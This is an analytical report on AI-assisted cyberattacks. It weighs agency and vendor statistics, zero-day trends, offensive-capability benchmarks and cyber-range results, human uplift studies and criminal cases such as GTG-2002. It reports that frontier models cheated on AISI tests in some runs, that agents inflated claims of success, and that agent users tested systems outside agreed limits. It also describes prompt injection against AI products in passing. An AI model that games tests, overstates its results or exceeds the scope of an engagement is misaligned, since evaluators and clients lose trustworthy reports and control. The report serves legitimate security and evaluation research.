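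All five Swiss reports arrived within days of each other, and small and medium-sized companies volunteered some of them. This could reflect a sudden burst of attacks. Publicity could also have led victims to recognise what had happened to them, since the FBI had issued its ARTEX alert less than two weeks earlier.

CISA has said it responded to "numerous" incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks but has not given a count, so the number could be a dozen or several hundred.

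The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reports a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks in Britain since September. The timing fits the spread of ARTEX, which attackers were using by August. But the report gives no starting figure, so readers cannot tell how large the rise was. A "marked rise" could mean an increase from five attacks to twenty or from 500 to 700.

NCSC's statement is consistent with what experts said in early November, when they had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of newly found vulnerabilities. According to The Hacker News, the attackers NCSC described used old weaknesses, such as default passwords and login details that programmers had left in shared code. Attacks of this kind can increase without anyone exploiting a newly found flaw.

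Italy's national response team has also described large campaigns. In cases it observed itself, agents broke into many systems within a few hours. The team didn't give a total either.

These agencies mostly learn about attacks from victims who report them, so they miss victims who don't know they were attacked or don't want to say so. They have nothing to sell, but they want organisations to follow their advice and governments to fund their work, and an alarming threat helps with both. They may also have good reasons to keep exact numbers secret, since a count can show attackers how much the authorities have discovered. Allied agencies also share warnings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements.

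### Does AI explain the rise in zero-days?

Counts of exploited zero-days go back further than counts of AI attacks, and they do not depend on deciding whether the attacker used AI. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) gives Google's totals as 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The 2025 total averages about eight a month. Otto reports that the rate rose in 2026, first to 11 a month and then to 22 in August.

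August's count is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it would take several similar months after it to establish a trend. If zero-days were discovered independently at a steady 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would come about once in 37 years. Extreme months are much more likely than that because an attacker may use several zero-days in one operation, and an investigator who uncovers that operation adds them all to the count at once.

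Better detection could also raise the figures, because a zero-day is counted only after somebody finds it. Defenders now use AI to investigate suspicious activity, and may be catching zero-days they would have missed in 2025.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast people find and exploit vulnerabilities. Google attributed the year's rise in exploitation to attackers quickly using high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days" (quoted in Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*).

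Google's numbers do not fit this explanation very well. It counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities between January and August, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025, so the monthly average rose from 10.6 to 17.6. If there were 11 zero-days a month from January to July and 22 in August, the monthly average for zero-days rose from 7.5 to 12.4. Zero-days would then account for 4.9 of the seven extra vulnerabilities a month, or about 70% of the rise. Unless Google counted zero-days and exploited vulnerabilities in different ways, zero-days mattered more than its explanation suggests.

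AI can also increase exploitation by attackers who do not use it. Greig describes a flaw in BeyondTrust software that a security firm's AI agent found by itself. Google saw one group exploiting the flaw within four days of the public announcement, and five more were doing so by the end of the week. These groups may or may not have used AI, but they would not have had this flaw to exploit so soon if the agent had not found it.

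Few AI-discovered flaws have led to attacks. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) covers a report by the company VulnCheck on the first half of 2026. VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI's help, of which attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. This is about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) adds that the number of published vulnerabilities rose by 45% from the previous six months, while the number known to be exploited rose by only 10%.

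These figures are good evidence against the fear that every flaw AI finds will soon lead to an attack. They are much weaker evidence about criminals who use AI to find flaws, because criminals do not publish their discoveries and credit the model. The data also end in June, before the jump in August, and several of the big AI programmes for finding flaws started only in April or May. Evidence of exploitation often appears late, so the total of 14 will probably grow.

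VulnCheck sells information about which vulnerabilities attackers are exploiting, so it has a commercial interest in finding that only a few of a rapidly growing number matter, though the finding may well be correct.

Different measures can move in opposite directions. Recorded Future's *August 2026 CVE Landscape* (2026) reports that the number of high-impact vulnerabilities needing urgent attention fell by 14% from July to August, to 73. This does not contradict Google's figure, because Recorded Future, which also sells threat information, counted the flaws to fix first, whether or not they were zero-days.

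Counts of published exploits are even worse evidence. Hundreds followed October's two PHP patches, but most did not work. Someone who counted them without testing them would have seen an enormous increase in danger, when much of the real increase was in defenders' workload.

AI is a plausible cause of some of the rise in zero-days, especially since Google believes criminals have already developed one with AI's help. But none of these figures shows how many of August's 22 zero-days were found by attackers using AI.

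### Are the methods new?

Most organisations that have examined AI-assisted attacks say the methods are old. CISA and NCSC describe familiar weaknesses that attackers now exploit faster. Google's November report, as Markovic quotes it, says "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same" but that their speed and scale create a new problem for defenders.

The best-known figure is in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. Verizon looked at what attackers had asked an AI system to help their malware do, and counted the existing examples of malware that already did the same thing. The median was 55 examples. Fewer than 2.5% of the 9,897 "AI-assisted malware observations" involved a technique for which Verizon knew of at most one example. TechTarget applied the percentage to AI-assisted actions in general, but Verizon's wording covers only malware.

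The blog post *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026) says the data come from 793 Claude users against whom Anthropic took action between March 2025 and February 2026. This sample leaves out attackers whom Anthropic did not catch and those who used other companies' models or ran open-weight models on their own machines. An attacker with a new idea may also have been more careful to avoid detection. And 2.5% of 9,897 is about 247, so the finding is consistent with a fair number of unusual requests.

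Verizon acknowledges in its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), that its report's data predate the latest advances in AI models. The report is therefore strong evidence about how attackers used AI in 2025, but weak evidence about the agents that spread in the autumn of 2026.

More basically, a list of techniques cannot record how an attack was organised. Guru and colleagues matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques called MITRE ATT&CK. Every observation fitted, but the catalogue had no entry for an agent that links the stages of an attack and decides for itself what to do next. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, and dozens of attackers whom Anthropic rated as a medium risk used about as many. GTG-1002 stood out because Claude carried out so many of its techniques in sequence.

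That way of working was still uncommon in Anthropic's sample. Only 54 of the 832 accounts, or 6.5%, used Claude to move from one system to another inside a network. Most attackers wanted help with preparation, such as writing malware. But requests related to live operations became more common in the second half of the year. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%, although the company says better detection may explain part of the increase.

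Both companies have commercial interests in these findings. Verizon sells security services, and its advice to concentrate on the basics suits customers who already buy them. Anthropic sells Claude, the model that the attackers misused. The company gains if people believe that it catches misuse and that Claude mostly helps attackers do what they could already do. Its criticism of the technique list is more credible because it goes against the second of those beliefs.

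Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) finds that AI is shortening attacks rather than creating new types, and calls the evidence of entirely new types "limited rather than absent". Its main example is an attacker who used about a dozen agents to write and test malware, and did weeks of work in days. The agents reported almost complete success against security products, but Sophos found that the evidence did not fully support this. The case was unusual because the attacker had left the system on a device Sophos could examine. The company believes AI-assisted attacks are more common than any security company can prove.

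Sophos sells security software and a monitoring service, so it benefits from the message that attacks are familiar but faster. That message suggests that existing products still work and that customers need someone to watch for alerts around the clock. The latest events in its report date from June 2026, so it too doesn't cover the autumn.

Greater speed can make an old method much more dangerous. A firm that checks its alerts every morning has about three chances to notice a three-day attack before it ends, but may have none if the same attack takes six hours.

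Some malware works in a new way. Sophos describes one example, LameHug, which Ukraine's computer emergency response team linked with moderate confidence to the state-backed group APT28. While running on a victim's computer, it used an open-weight model to write commands suited to that machine, whereas ordinary malware arrives with its commands already written. The aim was still to explore the victim's system, which intruders have always done.

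AI products are also a new target for attackers. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in a document or web page, hoping that an AI agent will obey them. VulnCheck counted 28 exploited vulnerabilities in AI products in the first half of 2026, just under 6% of all those it recorded. In one case, attackers broke into LangFlow, a tool for building AI systems, and stole login details that probably gave access to commercial models. They also installed software that mined cryptocurrency on the victims' computers, a crime that long predates AI agents.

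## How well do AI agents attack in controlled tests?

By December 2026, agents running on the best models could solve most expert-level hacking puzzles in controlled tests, exploit many known flaws and take over a carefully secured practice network, at least when nobody was defending it. In these tests, researchers choose the target, set the budget and can read everything the agent did, whereas records of real attacks cover only what attackers have tried and investigators have noticed.

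### Puzzles

Many tests are based on capture the flag, a game that security enthusiasts play. The organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately weak system, and the player has to break in to read it. The player knows there is a way in, which a real attacker cannot count on, and nobody defends the system.

Models have improved quickly at these tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, reports that in 2023 they could do the work of an apprentice with less than a year's experience, and that in 2025 they began to complete expert-level tasks, which typically require at least ten years' experience. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes AISI's test set as 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty.

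Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and let only selected organisations use it. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time, averaged over five runs with a limit of 50 million tokens each. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes, so the limit restricts how much work an agent can do.

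A puzzle usually tests one skill at a time, so a high score does not show that an agent could manage a whole intrusion. Puzzles also stop being informative once models solve nearly all of them. Mythos Preview has more or less reached that point on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level puzzles, according to the research group Epoch AI's review of the public evidence on the model, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

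### Flaws in real software

Other tests use known vulnerabilities in widely used programs. The agent usually gets a description of the flaw and has to write an exploit for it, much as exploit_agent did with newly released patches. Nobody defends the program, though some tests leave its built-in protections on.

Scores depend heavily on what counts as success. CyberGym covers 1,507 past vulnerabilities, and the agent only has to make the program crash. ExploitGym covers 898 and requires the agent to run code of its own choosing, but with the standard protections off. ExploitBench covers 41 vulnerabilities in V8, a program that runs the code in web pages. It keeps the protections on and gives partial credit for progress towards running code of the agent's choosing.

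OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). But the company worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. The model scored 39.0% on the new set, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder, so the drop does not prove that Astra had memorised the older ones. Still, the 39% score is the better guide to what the model could do with newly disclosed flaws.

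Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym. The test's creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of its flaws can lead to a full exploit. If that holds for the version OpenAI used, Astra succeeded on roughly two-thirds of the flaws that could be fully exploited.

Testing whether agents can find flaws is harder, because researchers may not know which flaws exist. One solution is to plant flaws for the agents to find. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, a US military research agency, AI systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43, TechInformed reported.

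The security company Irregular tests agents on current software and devices with no deliberately planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 226 such challenges. Astra solved 86 and Sol 34. Agents could solve some challenges using known flaws, so Astra's score is not a count of new vulnerabilities. Astra did find several zero-days that Sol missed. In one case, Irregular had turned off the barrier that normally contains a hacked browser, so the exploit would not have been enough on its own against an ordinary user.

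Irregular sorted the challenges by how hard it expected them to be. Astra solved 63% of the "easy" challenges, 30% of the "medium" ones and 39% of the "hard" ones, while neither model solved any of the "elite" ones. Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that people are not very good at predicting which challenges will be difficult for an agent.

### Practice networks

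A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent must complete a series of steps to reach a goal. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. The agent starts with access to the network. Nobody defends the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences.

Long attacks are difficult because each step is another chance to fail. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each of 32 steps right and one failure ends the attack, it finishes about 3% of the time (0.9³² ≈ 0.03). At 96% per step it finishes 27% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 72%. Real agents can retry a failed step, so these figures only illustrate how a modest gain in reliability per step can make a long attack much more likely to succeed.

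| Practice network | Model | Runs | Full successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | 10 | 3 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 10 | 3 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 10 | 6 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 10 | 3 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 | 12 |

The early version of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It averaged 22 steps with a budget of 100 million tokens, while the next-best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The later version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before.

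The rise from three to six completed runs out of ten on The Last Ones could be luck. A model with a constant 45% chance of success would finish three or fewer of ten runs about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. However, the later version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

Zero Energy, AISI's newest range, is a much harder target. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and NCSC helped review its security. AISI did not plant a way in, so the agents had to find one that the designers had missed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to stop customers from misusing the models.

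The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) criticises news coverage that compared this with AISI's five months of work on the range, because AISI spent that time designing, building and securing the range, not attacking it.

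GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but it may not always succeed. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of twelve successes in twelve runs (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). More importantly, a mistake in the set-up gave the agents access to internal systems they should have had to reach by themselves. They had no login details, but Thesis9 reports that AISI treats them as having started with a foothold. The test is therefore better evidence that agents can spread through a well-secured network than that they can get into one.

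Some of Zero Energy's other features made the task easier than a real attack. Automated protection was running, but no security team watched for alerts. One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well on the simulated machines, and the software lacked the latest patches. The task may have been harder in other ways, because the agents had no internet access and a small network without cloud services or real users has fewer ways in.

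Irregular has a separate set of ten long attack scenarios called CyScenarioBench. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 27%. In June, Epoch AI listed scores of 29% for Mythos Preview and 37% for its successor, Mythos 5, after checking with Irregular that results from different developers were comparable.

OpenAI now rates GPT-6 Astra and both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its risk scale. A model qualifies if it can write working zero-day exploits for many important, well-protected systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a broad goal. AISI thinks its Zero Energy results support the rating, especially on the second condition.

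The evidence on the first condition is more mixed. OpenAI reports that in tests led by experts, GPT-6 Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two may have tested different systems, and experts can sometimes get more out of a model than a standard test does. OpenAI benefits from a reputation for powerful models, but it also had a reason not to exaggerate, because the rating required it to add safeguards before release.

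### Was Mythos Preview a leap?

Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as a large advance in both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. An attacker needs both skills, but a model can improve much more at one than the other, so Epoch AI examined them separately.

For exploitation, it combined the results of about fifteen tests into one index and tracked the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview scored about as well as the trend predicted for a model released seven months later. The 90% confidence interval is 3 to 13 months, so the model was ahead of the trend, but by an uncertain amount. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

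There is only limited evidence for some people's conclusion that the two models were equally good. Both succeeded three times in ten on The Last Ones, but that result came from the early version of Mythos Preview. Several of the other tests used to compare them were too easy for both models to reveal much of a difference.

The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is harder to interpret. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations whose disclosures it could track as companies began using Mythos Preview to check their software. The count was 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and a large search with an older model might have found many of the same flaws. To separate the effect of the new model from that of the extra use, someone would have to test the old and new models on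 the same software with the same budget.

The new model found much less in curl, a data-transfer program that people had already checked with several AI tools. It reported five flaws, but only one was real, and it wasn't serious. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than the earlier tools. But curl is only one program, and it is a hard test because it has been checked far more thoroughly than most software.

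Epoch AI thinks the practical gain may be fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. That could still save a lot of work. In the earlier example, each genuine flaw cost $1,010 when a tenth of the reports were real. If half were real, each would cost $202, even if the model found no flaws that its predecessor had missed.

### How a doubling time is estimated

AISI also measures progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given chance of success, measured by the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

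Researchers estimate each leading model's horizon from its success rates on tasks of different lengths, then fit a curve to the results:

*H* = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Here *H*₀ is the horizon at the start, *t* is the number of months since then and *d* is the doubling time in months. If the horizon grows from 16 minutes to 64 in ten months, it has doubled twice, so the doubling time is five months.

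In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, which implies growth by a factor of eight in two years. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which implies a factor of about 34 over the same period. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the longest tasks. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. AISI timed experts on just over a third of all its tasks and had other experts estimate the rest. It has few timings for the longest six. If every task time were twice the true value, correcting them all would halve every horizon and leave the doubling time unchanged. An error in only the long tasks would change the doubling time. Suppose the horizon appears to double three times in 14 months, but the long tasks that determine the last horizon really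 take half as long as people thought. The horizon has then doubled only twice, and the doubling time is seven months instead of 4.7.

The test has also become too easy to measure the best models. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. Its horizon is evidently long, but measuring it would require harder tasks. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, partly to keep results from different years comparable. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

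Two checks make the February estimate more credible. The estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, and AISI gets 4.2 months from separate data on software tasks collected by METR, a research non-profit. These checks support the claim that progress was fast up to early 2026, but they are not a good reason to extend the curve for another two years.

### The International AI Safety Report and what followed

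The International AI Safety Report 2026 concludes that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without human help, as quoted by TechInformed. In the research it reviewed, agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they were doing and failed to recover from simple errors. The report adds that nobody had reported an attack that was autonomous from start to finish. GTG-1002 was not an exception, because people approved its most important steps.

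The first part of that judgement went out of date within the year, at least for practice networks. "Cannot reliably" was still fair in April, when a model finished The Last Ones in only three runs out of ten, but not after the Zero Energy results. The second part went out of date in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. SiliconANGLE counts the break-in among the first documented cases of an autonomous AI system attacking an outside target.

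Governments changed their assessments too. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months rather than years, as Martin reported. On 1 December, the day AISI published its results, Peter Haigh of NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. NCSC called the results "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports that NCSC also thinks risk assessments from 2025 or earlier are probably out of date.

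NCSC staff had helped review the range, so the agency's December assessment does not independently confirm the test. A week earlier, in November, the agency had said that attackers' agents, often running on cheap open-weight models, were using no new weaknesses. The two statements are consistent because the December assessment was about what the best models could do without safeguards, not what attackers were already doing.

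How soon attackers will have similar abilities depends partly on open-weight models. In July 2026, AISI found that recent ones matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap it measured through most of 2025 was six to ten months. If the newer gap applies to GPT-6 Astra, which came out in early September, an open-weight model could match it between January and April 2027. This is a rough guess, because AISI warned that its comparison could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the larger jumps of 2026.

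### Tests and real attacks

The main reason to think that the scores overstate what agents could do in a real attack is that the tests have no defenders. If each of 32 steps had a 5% chance of setting off an alert that somebody acted on in time, even an agent that never made a mistake would complete fewer than one attack in five (0.95³² ≈ 0.19).

Progress has also been slower in "evasion", the skill that seems most relevant to defended networks. In Irregular's short tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in both attacking simulated networks and exploiting vulnerabilities, improving on GPT-5.6 Sol in each. In evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol scored 51%. The whole set had only 22 tasks, but the result fits Google's observation that current attack frameworks give up stealth for speed.

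Agents can also inflate their scores by breaking the rules of a test. Every model that AISI checked for this tried it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists rates for five models, ranging from 7.8% to 14.1% of runs.

Small token budgets, by contrast, can make agents look less capable than they are. Budgets used to matter little, AISI explains, because older models got stuck early and extra computing mostly added to the bill. Newer models keep making progress as they use more. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, no model that AISI tested solved *The Last Ones* with fewer than 30 million tokens. Every model would have failed with the 2.5 million tokens that AISI allows for its short tasks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack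 Scenarios* compared seven models on AISI's two older ranges and found no point at which more computing stopped helping.

Better tools or an experienced person who steers the agent when it gets stuck could also raise the scores. AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling" for this reason. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which requires experiments with people.

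AI agents succeed much less often in real attacks than the best agents do on practice networks. Agents in the website campaign got into about one site in twelve. Defenders and cost probably each explain part of the gap. The attacker spent $5,000 on AI to target 1,200 sites. Spending as much on each site as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost would have brought the total to about $200,000. A criminal with many possible victims can do better by giving up early and moving on, so a low success rate in real attacks does not show that the agents could not have done better.

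The lack of defenders in these tests also matters less for some victims than for others. A small water utility with nobody monitoring its systems overnight is much like an undefended practice network, and those systems may be less secure than Zero Energy's. The tests may already be a fairly realistic guide to what an agent could do once inside such organisations. AISI's tests so far provide little evidence about attacks on well-defended organisations, but AISI is working on ranges with active defences.

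## Do the tools help beginners or mainly experienced attackers?

AI could make attacks more common by letting unskilled people carry them out for the first time, or by letting experienced attackers carry out more of them. Both may be happening, but it matters which accounts for more of the increase. If a small group of experienced criminals does most of the damage, arresting a few of them can reduce it substantially, but arrests achieve much less against thousands of newcomers.

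Counting attacks does not show whether AI tools help beginners or mainly experienced attackers. Suppose 1,000 experienced criminals each attack ten firms a year, 10,000 attacks in total. If AI lets each of them attack fifty firms, the total rises to 50,000. It also rises to 50,000 if they carry on as before and 10,000 beginners join them, each attacking four firms.

The best evidence would come from experiments that give beginners and experts the same tasks and randomly assign who gets AI. Even then, the answer can depend on how researchers measure the gain. If AI raises beginners' success rate from 2% to 20% and experts' from 60% to 80%, experts gain slightly more in percentage points (20 versus 18), but beginners succeed ten times as often and experts a third more often.

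Few such experiments exist. The risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks*, for example, use estimates from human experts and from language models simulating experts.

### Experiments with people

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the research organisation RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. About half of the 157 participants had access to leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants' tasks included carrying out three simulated attacks from start to finish. AI raised the completion rate for the easiest attack by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Nearly everyone failed the two harder attacks, with or without AI.

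Most of the gains were not statistically significant, which means that chance could easily have produced them. To see how much doubt that leaves, suppose there were 40 novices with AI and 40 without, and that about 30% finished. The margin of error on the novices' gain would be about 20 percentage points either way:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 40) ≈ 0.20

A measured gain of 18 points could then reflect a real effect of anywhere from zero to nearly 40 points. The 13-point gap between novices and technical participants would be even less certain. The trial was too small to detect anything but a large effect, so it doesn't show that AI failed to help novices.

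Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every step. Half of the people with AI got a refusal from a model at some point, so a model without safeguards might have helped more.

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer difference between novices and experts in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without seeing its original code. In the study, 24 novices and 24 experts each analysed two programs, one of them with AI help. AI roughly doubled the rate at which novices came to understand a program, bringing them to about the experts' level. Experts gained little, and false leads about vulnerabilities sometimes set them back.

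The doubling is uncertain because the paper gives two figures for the novices' unaided rate. It is based on a rise from 0.04 points a minute without AI to 0.07 with it, but elsewhere the paper gives the unaided rate as 0.06, which would make the gain only about a sixth. The experiment also tested understanding rather than the ability to carry out attacks, and it used models such as GPT-4o that were already old by 2026.

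In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 40 people into pairs with similar penetration-testing experience and randomly gave one member of each pair a coding agent running on a DeepSeek model. Everyone then had eight hours to attack the same practice network. People with the agent made an average of 15.3 valid findings, compared with 5.6 for those without it. Thirteen of the 20 people with the agent got into the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it.

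The scores suggest that the agent helped typical participants more than the best ones. Without AI, the top score was 158 points, about twelve times the median of 13. With AI, the top score was 135, about 2.4 times the median of 56.5. However, each top score comes from a single person, and the main results pool people with different amounts of experience, so they do not directly show who gained most.

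Using an agent also made people more likely to test systems outside the agreed limits. Fifteen of the 20 people with an agent did so, compared with two of the 20 without one. A beginner who cannot follow what an agent is doing may find it especially hard to keep it within those limits.

One competition, however, suggests that AI agents mainly help experienced teams. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a November 2025 event where the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. Experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less skilled teams had weaker results, possibly because they lacked the knowledge to set up and correct an agent. But this was not a randomised experiment, so the teams with AI may have differed from the rest in other ways. Hack The Box may also have a commercial interest in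 the findings, since its *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* is addressed to heads of security, who are potential customers.

The word "novice" covers very different people. Basque and colleagues' novices had two years' experience on average. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a researcher with a background in systems engineering but no hacking experience tried competition puzzles with an AI framework. More than half of the 41 participants in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) had little or no hacking expertise, but three-quarters were studying computer science or cybersecurity. Someone who has never written a program might gain more from the tools than any of these people, or might not get them to work at all.

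Inexperienced defenders can benefit too. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri (2025) asked 58 people to look for phishing emails or intrusions. With help from AI, they raised fewer false alarms about emails and missed fewer intrusions.

### Tests without beginners

Researchers sometimes use "uplift" for tests of a model rather than of people. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, presents a test built from eight tasks that an unskilled attacker might try. ("Script kiddie" is an old, scornful name for someone who attacks with other people's programs.) Such a test can show whether a model is able and willing to help, but not whether a beginner would notice a wrong answer or know how to use a right one.

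That limitation matters less as agents do more of the work. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the challenges from RAND's trial. It solved each one in under an hour, including those that nearly all the human participants had failed to solve, and the AI cost less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required no security knowledge, and stepped in only when a program got stuck.

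If an agent can do a task from a plain request, anyone who can install it and make the request can probably get the task done. The result is therefore good evidence that beginners can now do more than the trial's participants could with the chatbots of 2025. But the challenges had known solutions, and nobody was defending the targets. One model also benefited from progress that another model had made on the same target, which saved time and money.

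Yu and colleagues' experiment shows that a person can still help the agent. In a single run with nobody steering it, the agent made 22 valid findings, more than the average participant in either group, but never reached the internal network. Participants with the same agent intervened about 57 times each. One participant's agent reported that it had run out of options, but the participant told it to keep looking and it eventually got in. Another participant accepted a similar report and stopped.

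This kind of steering may soon matter less, since GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's Zero Energy network without it. For now, a beginner using a cheaper model may still give up where an experienced attacker would know to continue.

### Criminals who depended on AI

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a ransomware seller who seemed unable to write or repair the more complex parts of the software without Claude. The seller, who was in Britain and whom Anthropic calls GTG-5004, used Claude to develop the ransomware and sold it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200, depending on the package.

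Anthropic could see what the seller asked Claude to do, but those requests don't prove that the seller needed Claude, because people also ask for help with things they could do themselves. Even if the seller did depend on Claude, the case is about making a tool rather than carrying out an attack. Anthropic reports no victims of this ransomware, and a buyer would still have had to break into a system to use it.

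The other well-known case in the report, GTG-2002, is better evidence that AI lets one person do much more. A single operator used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and threatened to publish their data unless they paid. Claude helped with the break-ins, selected the data to steal and analysed victims' finances to set the ransom demands. These ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000, but Anthropic does not say how much anyone paid.

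Anthropic concluded that one operator could now have the impact of an entire criminal team. This mainly saves labour. The operator had given Claude a file of preferred methods, including a plan for exploring each new network. They probably already knew the work well, unless they had copied the file from somebody else.

Amazon investigated a less skilled attacker in early 2026. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking person or small group who used at least two commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries in less than six weeks. The attacker got in through weak passwords on devices whose controls were open to the internet, then stole complete password databases from some organisations.

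Amazon rated the attacker's skill as low to medium. When a system was patched or a plan failed for some other reason, the attacker could not adapt and moved on to an easier target. Amazon's evidence is unusually good because the attacker had left plans and notes about failures on an open server. AI let the attacker work on a scale that used to require a larger and more skilled team, but the attacker was still not good at breaking into well-protected systems.

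Skilled groups use the same models, which they would have little reason to do if AI helped only beginners. Anthropic found that a Chinese attacker with expertise in several kinds of system had used Claude against Vietnamese targets for nine months. GTG-1002 and Storm-0940 also had links to the Chinese state.

People who work for a state are not always skilled, however. Anthropic also found North Koreans who had taken jobs at Western technology companies under false identities and seemed unable to write basic code without Claude. North Korea used to spend years training people for this work. These workers wanted salaries rather than access to victims' networks, but a government could use AI in the same way to employ less skilled attackers.

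### Teenagers in Japan

Japanese police have arrested several teenagers who allegedly used ChatGPT in cyberattacks. Several of the suspects could already program, so AI may not be what turned them into hackers.

In December 2025, police arrested a 17-year-old boy who allegedly took about 7.25 million membership records from the internet café chain Kaikatsu Club with a program he had made using ChatGPT. According to Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025), he had started programming at primary school and had won an award in a cybersecurity competition. Police later arrested a second suspect, an 18-year-old who had once come third in such a competition and who denied parts of the allegations.

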